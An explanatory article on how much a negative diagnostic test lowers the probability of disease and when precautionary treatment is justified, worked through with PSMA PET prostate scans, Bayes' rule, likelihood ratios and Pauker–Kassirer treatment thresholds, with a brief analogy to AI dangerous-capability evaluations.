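# Precautionary treatment when tests detect only part of a hazard

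## What a negative result means when a test misses cases

Doctors sometimes treat a patient for a disease despite a negative test result, because most medical tests miss some of the people who have the disease. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of disease without bringing it to zero. Precautionary treatment can save a life, but it can also put a healthy person through unnecessary surgery, radiation or months of drugs. Choosing sensibly starts with working out how likely the disease still is after the negative result.

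A man with newly diagnosed prostate cancer of a type that often spreads has a PSMA PET scan before his operation. The scan, which uses a radioactive tracer that binds to a protein on prostate cancer cells, shows no cancer in his pelvic lymph nodes. Such scans miss many cases. *The German Cancer Consortium (DKTK) multi-center prospective phase 1/2 68Ga-PSMA-11 PET-imaging trial* (Giesel, Koerber and colleagues, 2025) compared the scan with laboratory examination of the removed tissue in 139 men. Cancer had reached the nodes in 55 of them, and the scan had shown it in 22. The man's doctors therefore have to decide whether to treat his lymph nodes despite the negative scan.

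Developers of AI models face a similar question when a model passes a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether it can do something that could cause severe harm. The evaluation may have missed the capability, so the developer has to decide whether to add protections anyway.

The hazard is the harmful condition that a test is meant to detect, such as cancer that has spread in a patient or a dangerous capability in a model. A test's sensitivity is the share of cases with the hazard that it detects, and its specificity is the share of cases without the hazard that it correctly clears. To measure either, researchers need a reference standard, which is a better method for establishing who had the hazard. In the prostate trial, this was the examination of removed tissue. A false negative is a case that has the hazard but tests negative. The prior probability is the probability of the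 hazard before the test result is known, and the remaining risk is its probability after a negative result. Medical papers more often report the negative predictive value, which is one minus the remaining risk, or the probability that a patient with a negative result is free of the disease.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a test is right among people whose true condition is already known. A doctor with a negative scan knows the result and needs to know how likely the patient is to have the condition. These probabilities can differ greatly. *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, gives rough figures for one example: about 70% of people with a brain tumour have headaches, while about one in a thousand people with a headache has a brain tumour.

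### Counting 1,000 patients

Suppose that 30% of men like this patient have cancer in their lymph nodes, and that the scan has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. These round numbers are fairly close to real ones. *A Comprehensive Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Role of Prostate-specific Membrane Antigen* (2025) pooled 51 studies of such scans and found a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 94%.

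In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such men, cancer has spread to the nodes in 300. The scan detects the spread in 180 of them (60%) and misses it in 120. It correctly clears 665 of the other 700 (95%) and wrongly flags 35.

| | Spread | No spread | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan positive | 180 | 35 | 215 |
| Scan negative | 120 | 665 | 785 |
| All | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The patient is in the row of negative scans, which includes 785 men. Of these, 120 have cancer in their nodes, so his remaining risk is 120/785, or 15.3%, roughly half his 30% risk before the scan.

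Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, is the same division written without the head count. With p for the prior probability:

remaining risk = p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

The numerator is the share of people tested who get a false negative. The denominator adds those who get a true negative, so it is the share of people tested who get any negative result. For the patient, this gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.665), again 15.3%.

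Health professionals make more accurate estimates from test results when they see the figures as numbers of people instead of probabilities. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 24 studies of how they read test results, and all five that examined the format found this effect.

A more sensitive scan greatly reduces the risk that remains after a negative result. At 95% sensitivity, with everything else unchanged, the scan misses 15 of the 300 men with spread and still clears 665 of the others. The remaining risk is then 15/680, or 2.2%.

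A lower prior risk reduces the risk left after a negative result just as much. If 1,000 men have the original scan, with its 60% sensitivity, and only 50 of them have spread, the scan misses 20 and correctly clears about 902, so 2.2% of the men with a negative result again have spread. A negative result from a mediocre scan in a low-risk man can therefore be as reassuring as one from an excellent scan in a high-risk man. *The Role of PSMA PET Imaging in Prostate Cancer* reports that the negative predictive value of PSMA PET fell from 99% to 84% as the share of patients with cancer in their lymph nodes rose from 5% to 40%. The risk remaining after a negative scan thus rose from 1% to 16%.

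A negative result hardly matters when the disease was already very likely before the test. The National Academies' *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes a patient with typical angina, chest pain that exertion reliably brings on. Such a patient has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease, and a normal exercise test lowers that only to 76%. According to the chapter, most physicians would start treatment at a considerably lower probability.

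### How much a negative result counts for

A second way of writing Bayes' rule separates what the doctor already knew about the patient from what the test has added. It uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus itself, so that a probability of 30% becomes odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after a negative result = prior odds × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

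The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of a negative result, which is the rate of negatives among people with the hazard divided by the rate among people without it. For the 60% scan it is 0.40/0.95, or 0.421. Multiplying 0.429 by 0.421 gives odds of 0.180, which convert back to a probability of 15.3% (0.180/1.180), the same as in the head count. For the 95% scan the ratio is 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and the same steps give 2.2%.

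A negative result is evidence against the hazard if its likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, is below one. This is true of any test that is better than chance, meaning that people with the hazard test positive more often than people without it. For such a test, sensitivity is greater than 1 − specificity, so 1 − sensitivity is less than specificity. A negative result therefore lowers the odds of the hazard, unless the prior was already 0 or 100%. If a positive scan would have raised the probability of spread, a negative scan must lower it.

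A test that flags 5% of people at random fails the condition. Its sensitivity is 5% and its specificity is 95%, so its likelihood ratio is exactly one and a negative result doesn't change the odds. One published study looks worse. It is among thirteen studies, tabulated in the National Academies chapter, of CT scanning for the spread of lung cancer to the centre of the chest. The scan was positive in 29% of the patients with spread and 54% of those without it. Taken at face value, a clear scan in that study multiplied the odds of spread by about 1.5. More likely, something was wrong with the study or its sample, since the best of the thirteen had likelihood ratios under 0.1.

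Clinicians often treat a negative result as if it carried no information. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave clinical scenarios to 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. For a 45-year-old woman with no risk factors, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5% both before a mammogram and after a negative one. A negative mammogram has an estimated likelihood ratio between 0.05 and 0.24, so the odds should have dropped at least fourfold. In one of the studies that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, 56% of participants even raised their estimate after a negative result.

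How far a negative result lowers the odds depends almost entirely on the test's sensitivity. When specificity is close to 100%, the likelihood ratio is close to one minus sensitivity, so a negative result multiplies the odds by about the share of true cases that the test misses. If the test misses half of true cases, a negative result roughly halves the odds, and if it misses 1%, a negative result divides them by about 100. Specificity has little effect. In the worked example, lowering it from 95% to 80% increases the remaining risk from 15.3% to 17.6%, and raising it to 100% reduces the risk only to 14.6%. Specificity matters a great deal when interpreting a positive result.

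This arithmetic assumes that one sensitivity figure holds for every patient, which is rarely quite true. PSMA PET misses small deposits of cancer far more often than large ones. *PSMA PET in Lymph Node Staging of Prostate Cancer* (Esperto, Pischetola and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which the deposits that the scan missed had a median size of 1.5 mm, compared with 5.5 mm for those it found. A clear scan is therefore less reassuring than the average figure implies for a man whose cancer, if it has spread, has probably spread only in tiny deposits.

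The same fact limits what a repeat scan can do. If the misses were random, a second negative would multiply the odds by 0.421 again and lower the patient's risk from 15.3% to about 7%. If instead the scanner cannot resolve deposits below a certain size, the second scan will miss the same ones as the first, and the risk will stay near 15%. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the second test performs equally well whatever the first one showed. The National Academies chapter warns that researchers seldom check this.

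### Three shares that are easy to confuse

The table of 1,000 men contains three different error rates. The scan misses 120 of the 300 men with spread, or 40% of true cases. Those 120 men are among the 785 with negative scans, so the remaining risk after a negative scan is 15.3%. The scan misclassifies 155 of the 1,000 men (the 120 it misses plus the 35 it wrongly flags), an overall error rate of 15.5%. The remaining risk and the overall error rate are close here only by coincidence.

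They differ in real data. In the prostate trial, the reported accuracy figures imply that 33 men whose cancer had spread had negative scans. For comparison, *Preoperative and Intraoperative Identification of Sentinel Lymph Nodes in Melanoma Surgery* gives counts from the Sunbelt Melanoma Trial. In that trial, surgeons removed skin cancer patients' sentinel node, the first lymph node that drains the tumour, and examined it for cancer.

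| | True cases missed | Negatives that are false | All patients misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 120 of 300 (40%) | 120 of 785 (15.3%) | 155 of 1,000 (15.5%) |
| Prostate scan trial | 33 of 55 (60%) | 33 of 116 (28.4%) | 34 of 139 (24.5%) |
| Melanoma node biopsy | 59 of 545 (10.8%) | 59 of 1,965 (3.0%) | 59 of 2,451 (2.4%) |

The term "false-negative rate" adds to the confusion because writers define it differently. It usually means the share of true cases missed, but UCSF points out that some writers divide the false negatives by all negative results and others by everyone tested. *A prospective pilot study of detection of sentinel lymph nodes in gynaecological cancers*, for example, divides by everyone tested. The scan in the worked example has a false-negative rate of 40% under the usual definition but 12% under that study's definition.

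Confusing the share of infections a test misses with the chance of infection after a negative result leads to bad decisions. The UCSF chapter describes an argument its authors have often heard from doctors: a urinalysis misses about 20% of urinary tract infections, so a child with a negative urinalysis has a 20% chance of infection and should always have a urine culture as well. The 20% chance does not follow from the 20% miss rate, because it also depends on the child's risk before the test. Suppose two boys aged two months have a urinalysis with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. The first is uncircumcised and has a high fever, which puts his risk before the test at about 40%. Among 590 such boys with a negative urinalysis, 80 would be infected, or about 14%. The second is circumcised and has a lower fever, so his risk before the test is about 2%. Among 837 boys like him with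 a negative result, 4 would be infected, or about 0.5%. The case for a culture is therefore strong for the first boy and weak for the second, even though the test misses 20% of infections in both groups.

When a hazard is rare, few of a test's negative results will be wrong even if the test is poor. Concluding from a low share of false negatives among the negatives that the test must be good is therefore a mistake, and it is at least as tempting as the opposite one. Among women in their forties who have not had a mammogram before, about 0.28% have invasive breast cancer. With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 93%, a negative mammogram leaves a risk of 0.075%. Nearly all of that reassurance comes from the low risk before the test, since a clinic that reported every mammogram as negative without looking at it would still be right about 99.72% of them.

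An error in the prior probability can outweigh the information from a test. Morgan and colleagues described a 35-year-old smoker with fever, a cough and worsening breathlessness, and asked respondents to estimate the probability of pneumonia. After a negative chest X-ray, the median estimate was 50%, but the evidence supports 10% to 19%. Respondents weighed the X-ray about correctly, with an implied likelihood ratio of 0.3 that matched the published one, but they started at 80% instead of between 25% and 42%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a study of 414 doctors in Istanbul, found overestimates in all six of its scenarios.

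After that negative X-ray, 72.5% of the American respondents would still have prescribed antibiotics. That choice is easy to defend if the probability of pneumonia is 50%, as they estimated. At the probability the evidence supports, the choice depends on the treatment threshold, the probability above which treating is better than not treating. The National Academies chapter suggests that this threshold may be below 10% for antibiotics in pneumonia, so many respondents may have made the right decision even though their estimate was wrong.

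## When to treat despite a negative test

Whether a 15.3% risk of spread justifies treatment depends on how much treatment helps men who have the disease and how much it harms men who do not. In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for this comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It gives a treatment threshold for doctors who have run every suitable test and still cannot be sure of the diagnosis.

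### The treatment threshold

Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and let R be the net harm of treating a patient who does not. Both compare treatment with no treatment, and they need a common unit, such as years of life in good health.

If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain from treating instead of not treating is:

p × B − (1 − p) × R

The gain is zero when p equals R / (B + R) and positive when p is higher. Therefore:

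treatment threshold = R / (B + R)

Suppose B is 9 and R is 1 for the prostate patient, so that leaving cancer in his lymph nodes untreated would be nine times as bad as treating healthy nodes. His treatment threshold is then 1/10, or 10%. His remaining risk is 15.3%, so his doctors should treat him despite the negative scan.

Adding up the gains and losses across the whole group gives the same answer. If doctors treated all 785 men with negative scans, the 120 whose cancer had spread would gain 9 units each, or 1,080 in all, and the other 665 would lose 1 unit each, for a net gain of 415 units. After the more sensitive scan, which misses only 15 men, treating everyone with a negative result would gain 135 units and lose 665, for a net loss of 530.

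About 85% of the 785 men would be treated for a disease they don't have. Whether that is justified depends on the loss ratio, B/R, which is the net loss from leaving a true case untreated divided by the net loss from treating someone without the disease. The treatment threshold is 1/(1 + B/R), so a loss ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10% and a loss ratio of 99 gives 1%. A 50% threshold is right only when B and R are equal, though a doctor may find it hard to accept treating anyone who is more likely than not to be free of the disease.

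B and R are each the difference between two outcomes, so it is easy to use the wrong number. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a harm value to each of the four possible outcomes: 95 for untreated disease, 15 for treated disease, 5 for unneeded treatment and 0 for a healthy person left untreated. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, rather than 95, because disease still causes some harm when it is treated. R is 5 − 0 = 5, and the threshold is 5/85, or 5.9%.

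### Whether to test first

The 1975 formula applies once testing is over. Pauker and Kassirer's second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), covers the decision before testing, when a doctor can withhold treatment, test and follow the result, or treat without testing. Two thresholds on the prior probability separate these choices. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) restates the formulas in terms of what a test adds to the decision the doctor would make without it.

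If the prior is below the treatment threshold, the doctor would otherwise leave the patient untreated, so the test can help only by coming back positive. A true positive gains B, and it happens with probability p × sensitivity. A false positive loses R, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). The test itself may also cause a loss, T, through its risks and cost. Testing breaks even when the gain equals the two losses, which gives:

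testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × R + T] / [(1 − specificity) × R + sensitivity × B]

It is better neither to test nor to treat when the prior probability is below a threshold. This threshold is the harm from false positives plus the harm of the test, divided by the harm from false positives plus the benefit of finding true cases.

If the prior is above the treatment threshold, the doctor would otherwise treat, and only a negative result can change anything. A true negative spares a healthy patient the loss R, with probability (1 − p) × specificity. A false negative costs a sick patient the benefit B, with probability p × (1 − sensitivity). The break-even point is:

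test-treatment threshold = [specificity × R − T] / [specificity × R + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

The numerator is the harm that true negatives avoid, minus the harm of the test, and the denominator adds the benefit that false negatives miss. Above this prior, the doctor should treat without waiting for the test. According to Böttcher and Felder, the philosopher Charles Peirce worked out the value of a tornado forecast in much the same way in 1884, but he considered only places where tornadoes are rare, which left out the case where the danger is great enough to justify precautions by default.

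Here is how the two scans compare when the test is harmless (T = 0), specificity is 95%, and B and R are still 9 and 1.

| | 95% sensitivity | 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment threshold | 10% | 10% |
| Testing threshold | 0.05 / 8.60 = 0.6% | 0.05 / 5.45 = 0.9% |
| Test-treatment threshold | 0.95 / 1.40 = 68% | 0.95 / 4.55 = 21% |
| Risk after a negative result, from a 30% prior | 2.2% | 15.3% |

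The treatment threshold, R / (B + R), does not depend on the test's sensitivity or specificity, so a doctor who would treat at a 10% risk after an excellent scan should also treat at 10% after a poor one. Sensitivity does affect the risk that remains after a negative result and the range of priors in which testing can change the decision. That range runs from 0.6% to 68% with the better scan, but its upper limit falls to 21% with the poorer one. The patient's prior of 30% is above that limit, so his doctors could have decided to treat him before the scan.

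Nearly all of the change is in the upper (test-treatment) threshold because it depends on the share of cases the scan misses, which rises eightfold, from 5% to 40%. The testing threshold depends on the share the scan finds, which falls by only about a third, from 95% to 60%. A mediocre test can therefore still pick out people to treat in a low-risk group, but it is much less able to rule out the need for treatment in a high-risk group.

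If a test is itself harmful, the range of priors in which it is worth doing narrows at both ends. If the 60% scan did a twentieth as much harm as an unnecessary treatment (T = 0.05), the testing threshold would double to 1.8% and the test-treatment threshold would fall to 19.8%. A test is most useful when the prior equals the treatment threshold, because treating and not treating are then equally good. At that prior, this scan's benefit is 0.495 units per patient, so nobody should have the scan if T is higher than that.

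These formulas assume that the result is used only to choose between one treatment and none. A surgeon might still want the scan for a man at 30% to see where the cancer is. The formulas also assume that treatment would help the cases a test misses as much as the cases it finds. PSMA PET tends to miss the smallest deposits, and treating those might help more than average because the disease is at an early stage, or less because some of them would never have caused trouble. After a negative scan, B should be the benefit to men whose cancer the scan missed. If that were 5 instead of 9, the treatment threshold would be 16.7%, and the patient would fall just below it.

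### Tests that give a score

Many tests produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as positive. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) pointed out that doctors can adjust the sensitivity and specificity of such a test by moving this cut-off, whereas both are fixed for a test with only two possible results.

The best cut-off follows from Bayes' rule and the treatment threshold. The prior odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the particular score, and treatment is worthwhile when the resulting odds exceed R/B, which is the treatment threshold written as odds. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the rule:

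treat if the score's likelihood ratio > (R / B) × (1 − p) / p

The last fraction is the prior odds against the disease. The National Academies derive the same rule by minimising the combined burden of false positives and false negatives.

Suppose radiologists grade the 60% scan from 1 to 5 and report grades 4 and 5 as positive. The number of men at each grade below is invented, but the total is the same 1,000 men as before.

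| Grade | Men with spread | Men without spread | Likelihood ratio | Risk of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 7 | 40 | 94% |
| 4 | 60 | 28 | 5 | 68% |
| 3 | 45 | 70 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 45 | 175 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 1 | 30 | 420 | 0.17 | 7% |

At a prior of 30%, the required likelihood ratio is 1/9 × 0.70/0.30, or 0.26. Doctors should therefore treat men with grades 2 to 5 and leave the 450 men with grade 1 untreated. The "negative" report had combined men at 7% risk with men at 20% and 39%. For a group with a prior of 5%, the required ratio rises to 2.1, so doctors should treat only men with grades 4 and 5.

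Researchers often choose the cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a criterion known as Youden's index. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* shows that this builds in a loss ratio that nobody has chosen, because the ratio depends only on how common the disease is. At a prior of 30%, the index is the right criterion only if missing a case is 2.3 times as bad as treating a healthy person. In this example, it would put the cut-off at grade 3 and leave the men with grade 2 untreated, even though their probability of disease is twice the treatment threshold.

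Mungan (2026) argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors who treat a graded test as yes/no will also order it too rarely. The 1980 formulas use one fixed pair of sensitivity and specificity, but the best pair varies with the prior. Holding it fixed makes the testing threshold too high, the test-treatment threshold too low, or both. In the example, the yes/no version of the scan can change the decision for priors between 0.9% and 21%. With all five grades, the range is 0.3% to 40%, because a grade of 5 can justify treating a man at very low risk and a grade of 1 can justify not treating a man at fairly high risk. The patient's prior is 30%, so he should have the scan after all. Per 1,000 men like him, scanning everyone and treating all but those with grade 1 does 150 units better than treating everyone.

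This result is about the formula, and in practice doctors can test both too much and too little. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attack with an algorithm's estimate of each patient's risk. They found that doctors tested low-risk patients who did not benefit and failed to test high-risk ones. Using every grade also requires more data, since a study with 55 true cases may have only a handful at each grade. A doctor whose report says only "negative" cannot use the grades at all.

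### Cheap precautions and drastic ones

So far the patient has had only one possible treatment. Doctors usually have several, each with its own B and R and therefore its own threshold. Suppose his doctors can choose among the three below, again with invented values.

| Option | B | R | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the option above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer follow-up | 2 | 0.02 | 1% | – |
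| Radiation to the nodes | 9 | 1 | 10% | 12.3% |
| Radiation and long-term hormone drugs | 12 | 4 | 25% | 50% |

At a remaining risk of 15.3%, radiation is the best choice and adding hormone drugs is not worthwhile. At 2.2%, the risk after the more sensitive scan, only closer follow-up makes sense. Whether he should be treated depends on the treatment, because a risk too low to justify a drastic one may be high enough to justify a less burdensome one.

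The last column matters when the options are alternatives. Moving from follow-up to radiation adds 7 units of benefit and 0.98 of harm, so the threshold for the move is 0.98 / 7.98, or 12.3%, instead of 10%. An effective precaution that does little harm raises the threshold for a drastic one, because it already secures part of the benefit. But low harm alone does not justify a precaution. If follow-up caught the cancer too late to help much, so that its B was only 0.1, its threshold would be 16.7% and the patient would be better off without it.

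Doctors reason this way informally. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. The Merck Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* gives the example of a doctor who might start a safe antibiotic when a patient with diabetes has a 30% probability of a life-threatening infection. The threshold for a single treatment can also vary with how ill the patient is. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that in this infection of the membranes around the brain, withholding drugs from a severely ill patient does more harm than withholding them from a mildly ill one, so the sicker patient has the lower threshold.

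### Treatments that may fail

Treatment does not always work, and a patient whose treatment fails may suffer its side effects as well as the disease. In *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2017) calculate treatment thresholds that account for this uncertainty as well as uncertainty about the diagnosis. Their thresholds are higher than those for a treatment that always works, and in their applications the difference can be substantial.

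The effect comes through B. Suppose that successful treatment gains a patient with spread 9 units, while failed treatment costs him 1 unit, the same as unnecessary treatment. If treatment succeeds with probability s, then:

B = s × 9 − (1 − s) × 1

If treatment is certain to succeed, B is 9 and the threshold is 10%, as before. At a success rate of 70%, B falls to 6 and the threshold rises to 14.3%, which is still below the patient's 15.3%. At 60%, B is 5 and the threshold is 16.7%, so his doctors should no longer treat him. At a success rate of 10%, B is zero and treatment is not worthwhile even for a man who certainly has spread.

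Felder and Mayrhofer also calculate how likely treatment must be to succeed, at a given probability of disease, for it to be worth giving. For the patient, this threshold is about 65%. A high remaining risk therefore justifies treatment only if the treatment is likely enough to succeed. A doctor who estimated B only from patients whose treatment had succeeded would treat too many people.

The decision to treat also depends on attitudes to risk. An exercise in *Treatment Decisions Without Diagnostic Tests* (2017), a textbook chapter by the same two economists, concerns a patient whose health is 25 untreated, 36 if treatment succeeds and 16 if it fails. Success adds 11 points and failure subtracts 9, so a decision maker who cares only about average health should treat if success is more than 45% likely. Another decision maker might value health by its square root, which gives losses more weight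 than equal gains. On that scale, success raises the value from 5 to 6 and failure lowers it from 5 to 4, so treatment is worthwhile only if success is more than 50% likely.

### When B and R are uncertain

One objection is that B and R are unknown. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, think this is the main reason so few clinicians use the threshold formula almost fifty years after it appeared. The harms of treating or not treating include pain, expense and, for antibiotics, the spread of resistant bacteria, and there is no agreed way to add them up.

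*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine a treatment threshold. According to *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, earlier research found that half of primary care clinicians would treat a suspected urinary infection at a probability of 42.3%. That threshold implies a loss ratio of only 1.4, which seems low for a short course of antibiotics. Felder and Mayrhofer suggest that the risk of treatment failure might explain why studies find much higher thresholds than Pauker and Kassirer's formula implies.

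Nixon and colleagues start with the probability p and work out how many times worse failing to treat must be than treating needlessly for treatment to be worthwhile. This loss ratio must exceed (1 − p) / p, which is 4 when p is 20%. In one of their cases, a healthy 35-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Treating her is worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be more than about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues suggest making this comparison separately for her health, public health and money, starting with the most important. If the comparisons all lead to the same decision, the doctor doesn't have to combine them into a single figure.

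For the prostate patient, the required loss ratio is 665/120, or about 5.5. His doctors only have to judge whether missing his cancer would be more than 5.5 times as bad as treating him unnecessarily. They do not have to settle on a specific ratio such as 9, because any ratio from 6 to 600 leads to the same decision. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, make the similar point that a doctor needs to know only whether the probability of disease is above or below the threshold.

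With a more sensitive test, the decision depends less on the exact loss ratio. Böttcher and Felder show that a harmless test can change the decision only if the treatment threshold lies between the risk after a negative result and the risk after a positive one. For the 60% scan, these risks are 15.3% and 83.7%, so doctors should follow the scan if they think the loss ratio is between about 0.2 and 5.5. For the 95% scan, the upper limit is 44. After a negative result from the 60% scan, a doctor who puts the ratio at 40 would therefore treat, while one who puts it at 4 would not. After a negative result from the 95% scan, neither would treat.

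If treatment is worthwhile at some plausible values of B but not at others, the decision can be based on the average B, provided that the uncertainty about B is unrelated to whether the patient has the disease. This works because the formula for expected gain simply multiplies B by p. For example, if R is 1 and B is equally likely to be 3 or 15, the average B is 9, which gives a threshold of 10%, so the patient should be treated. Averaging the two thresholds, 25% and 6.25%, would instead give 15.6%, and the patient would wrongly go untreated.

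A wrong decision also does little harm when the true probability is near the threshold. In Dominitz and Manski's analysis, the loss is proportional to the distance between the two. The expected loss is 0.08 units if the patient's doctors treat him believing that B is 9 when it is really 5, compared with 0.53 units if they withhold treatment when B really is 9.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns against counting the same event twice. When a patient has had a blood clot in a vein, doctors must decide whether to keep him on drugs that prevent clots but cause bleeding. If they define the disease as the next clot, its probability goes into p and then again into B, as the harm that treatment would prevent. The paper instead takes the underlying condition as certain and sets a threshold for the risk of another clot, equal to the harm of treatment divided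 by the share of clots that it prevents. If a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, it would be worth taking above a recurrence risk of 2.5% for a patient who considered a serious bleed as bad as a clot. For a patient who considered a bleed twice as bad, the threshold would be 5%, so two patients with the same test result and the same risk can have good reason to choose differently.

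## How to decide when the miss rate is unknown

To compare the risk that remains after a negative result with the treatment threshold, doctors need to know the test's sensitivity, and they often don't have a reliable figure. They can still work out how sensitive the test would have to be for a negative result to justify withholding treatment, then judge whether it is likely to be that sensitive.

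### The required sensitivity

Withholding treatment is right when the odds of disease after a negative result are below R/B, the treatment threshold in odds form:

p / (1 − p) × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity < R / B

Solving for sensitivity gives the lowest value that will do:

required sensitivity = 1 − specificity × (R / B) × (1 − p) / p

For the prostate patient, the required sensitivity is 1 − 0.95 × 1/9 × 0.70/0.30, or about 75%. The 60% scan falls short of this and the 95% scan exceeds it. The required sensitivity rises with both the prior and the loss ratio, as these figures for a specificity of 95% show.

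| Prior probability | Loss ratio 3 | Loss ratio 9 | Loss ratio 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no minimum | no minimum | 82% |
| 10% | no minimum | 5% | 91% |
| 30% | 26% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 68% | 89% | 99% |

In the cases marked "No minimum", the prior probability of the hazard is already below the treatment threshold, so treatment remains unjustified after a negative result from any test better than chance.

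Cruz and Korthauer (2025), in *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients*, did this calculation for Galleri, a blood test that looks for traces of many cancers at once, in UK patients referred for suspected cancer. The national guideline recommends referral at a 3% risk, which implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. About 30% of patients with suspected lung cancer had cancer, so even with no false positives, the test would need a sensitivity above 92.8% for a negative result to justify cancelling the referral. Its measured sensitivity was 70.8%, and a negative result left a risk of 11.4%. The test detected a smaller share of cancers, 49.1%, among patients with suspected gynaecological cancer, but only 3.7% of these patients had cancer. A negative result lowered their risk to 1.9%, which is below the 3% threshold and could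 therefore justify cancelling the referral.

Now suppose the prostate patient's doctors know only that the scan's sensitivity is somewhere between 30% and 90%. His remaining risk is 24% if the sensitivity is 30% and 4.3% if it is 90%. Since the required sensitivity of 75% lies inside that range, the doctors should treat him only if the scan's true sensitivity is below 75%.

### Why measured sensitivity can mislead

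A published figure may still leave the miss rate uncertain, especially if it comes from a small study. In the German trial, the scan found cancer in 22 of 55 affected men, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 53% for its detection rate. A larger study would narrow that interval but would not remove errors caused by how researchers chose and checked their patients.

One such error arises when the reference standard misses cases. Suppose pathologists examine the nodes of the 1,000 men in the worked example and overlook the smallest deposits, so that they find cancer in only 225 of the 300 men who have it. If the scan missed the same 75 men, its 180 detections give an apparent sensitivity of 180/225, or 80%, above the required 75%. Only 45 of the 785 men with negative scans seem to have cancer, an apparent remaining risk of 5.7%, when the true figure is 15.3%. The doctors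 would then withhold treatment by mistake. A reference standard can also make a test look worse than it is if it labels healthy people as diseased, because researchers then count the test's correct negatives as misses.

*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) re-examines an influential 2020 study that recommended chest CT for detecting COVID-19. Of every 1,000 patients, 593 tested positive on PCR swabs, the reference standard. CT was positive in 572 of those 593, an apparent sensitivity of 96.5%. CT also flagged 303 of the 407 patients with negative swabs. If PCR misses one infection in ten and never gives a false positive, about 66 of those 407 were infected. CT's true sensitivity then lies between 87% and 97%, depending on how many of the 66 it flagged.

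Obradović and Ziegler show that the data do not even rule out that CT is useless, meaning that it flags infected and uninfected people equally often. But CT would then have flagged only about 5 of the 66 infected people whom PCR missed and 298 of the 341 uninfected people, which is mathematically possible but hard to believe. Their other example is a hypothetical test that meets health agencies' minimum standards for rapid COVID-19 tests (80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, measured against PCR) but could still be useless. They assume that PCR finds only 61% of infections, which implies that 98% of the people in the study were infected. These examples show that a test's apparent sensitivity does not guarantee its true sensitivity, but the likely error in an ordinary study is smaller.

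A second error, verification bias, occurs when researchers apply the reference standard mainly to people who test positive. Suppose surgeons remove and examine the nodes of all 215 men with positive scans but only a fifth of the 785 with negative ones. They will find 180 cancers in the first group and about 24 in the second, and calculate a sensitivity of 88% (180 of 204) when the true figure is 60%. The measured specificity will be too low, at 79% instead of 95%.

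This happens because doctors are reluctant to do an invasive procedure on someone whose test was clear. For example, men usually have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if their PSA blood test is above a cut-off, so little is known about cancer in the men below it (*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*). In PIOPED, a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test, an X-ray of the lung arteries, and the researchers relied on a different standard for the other 74 (*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). A review cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, though the reviews listed there are old.

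If the surgeons chose the fifth at random, they can multiply the 24 missed cases by five to get the true figure of 120. This correction becomes unreliable when they find only a few missed cases. Had they examined 1% of the men with negative scans, they would have found one or two cancers, or perhaps none, and multiplying by 100 would have given an estimate of 0, 100 or 200 missed cases, depending on chance.

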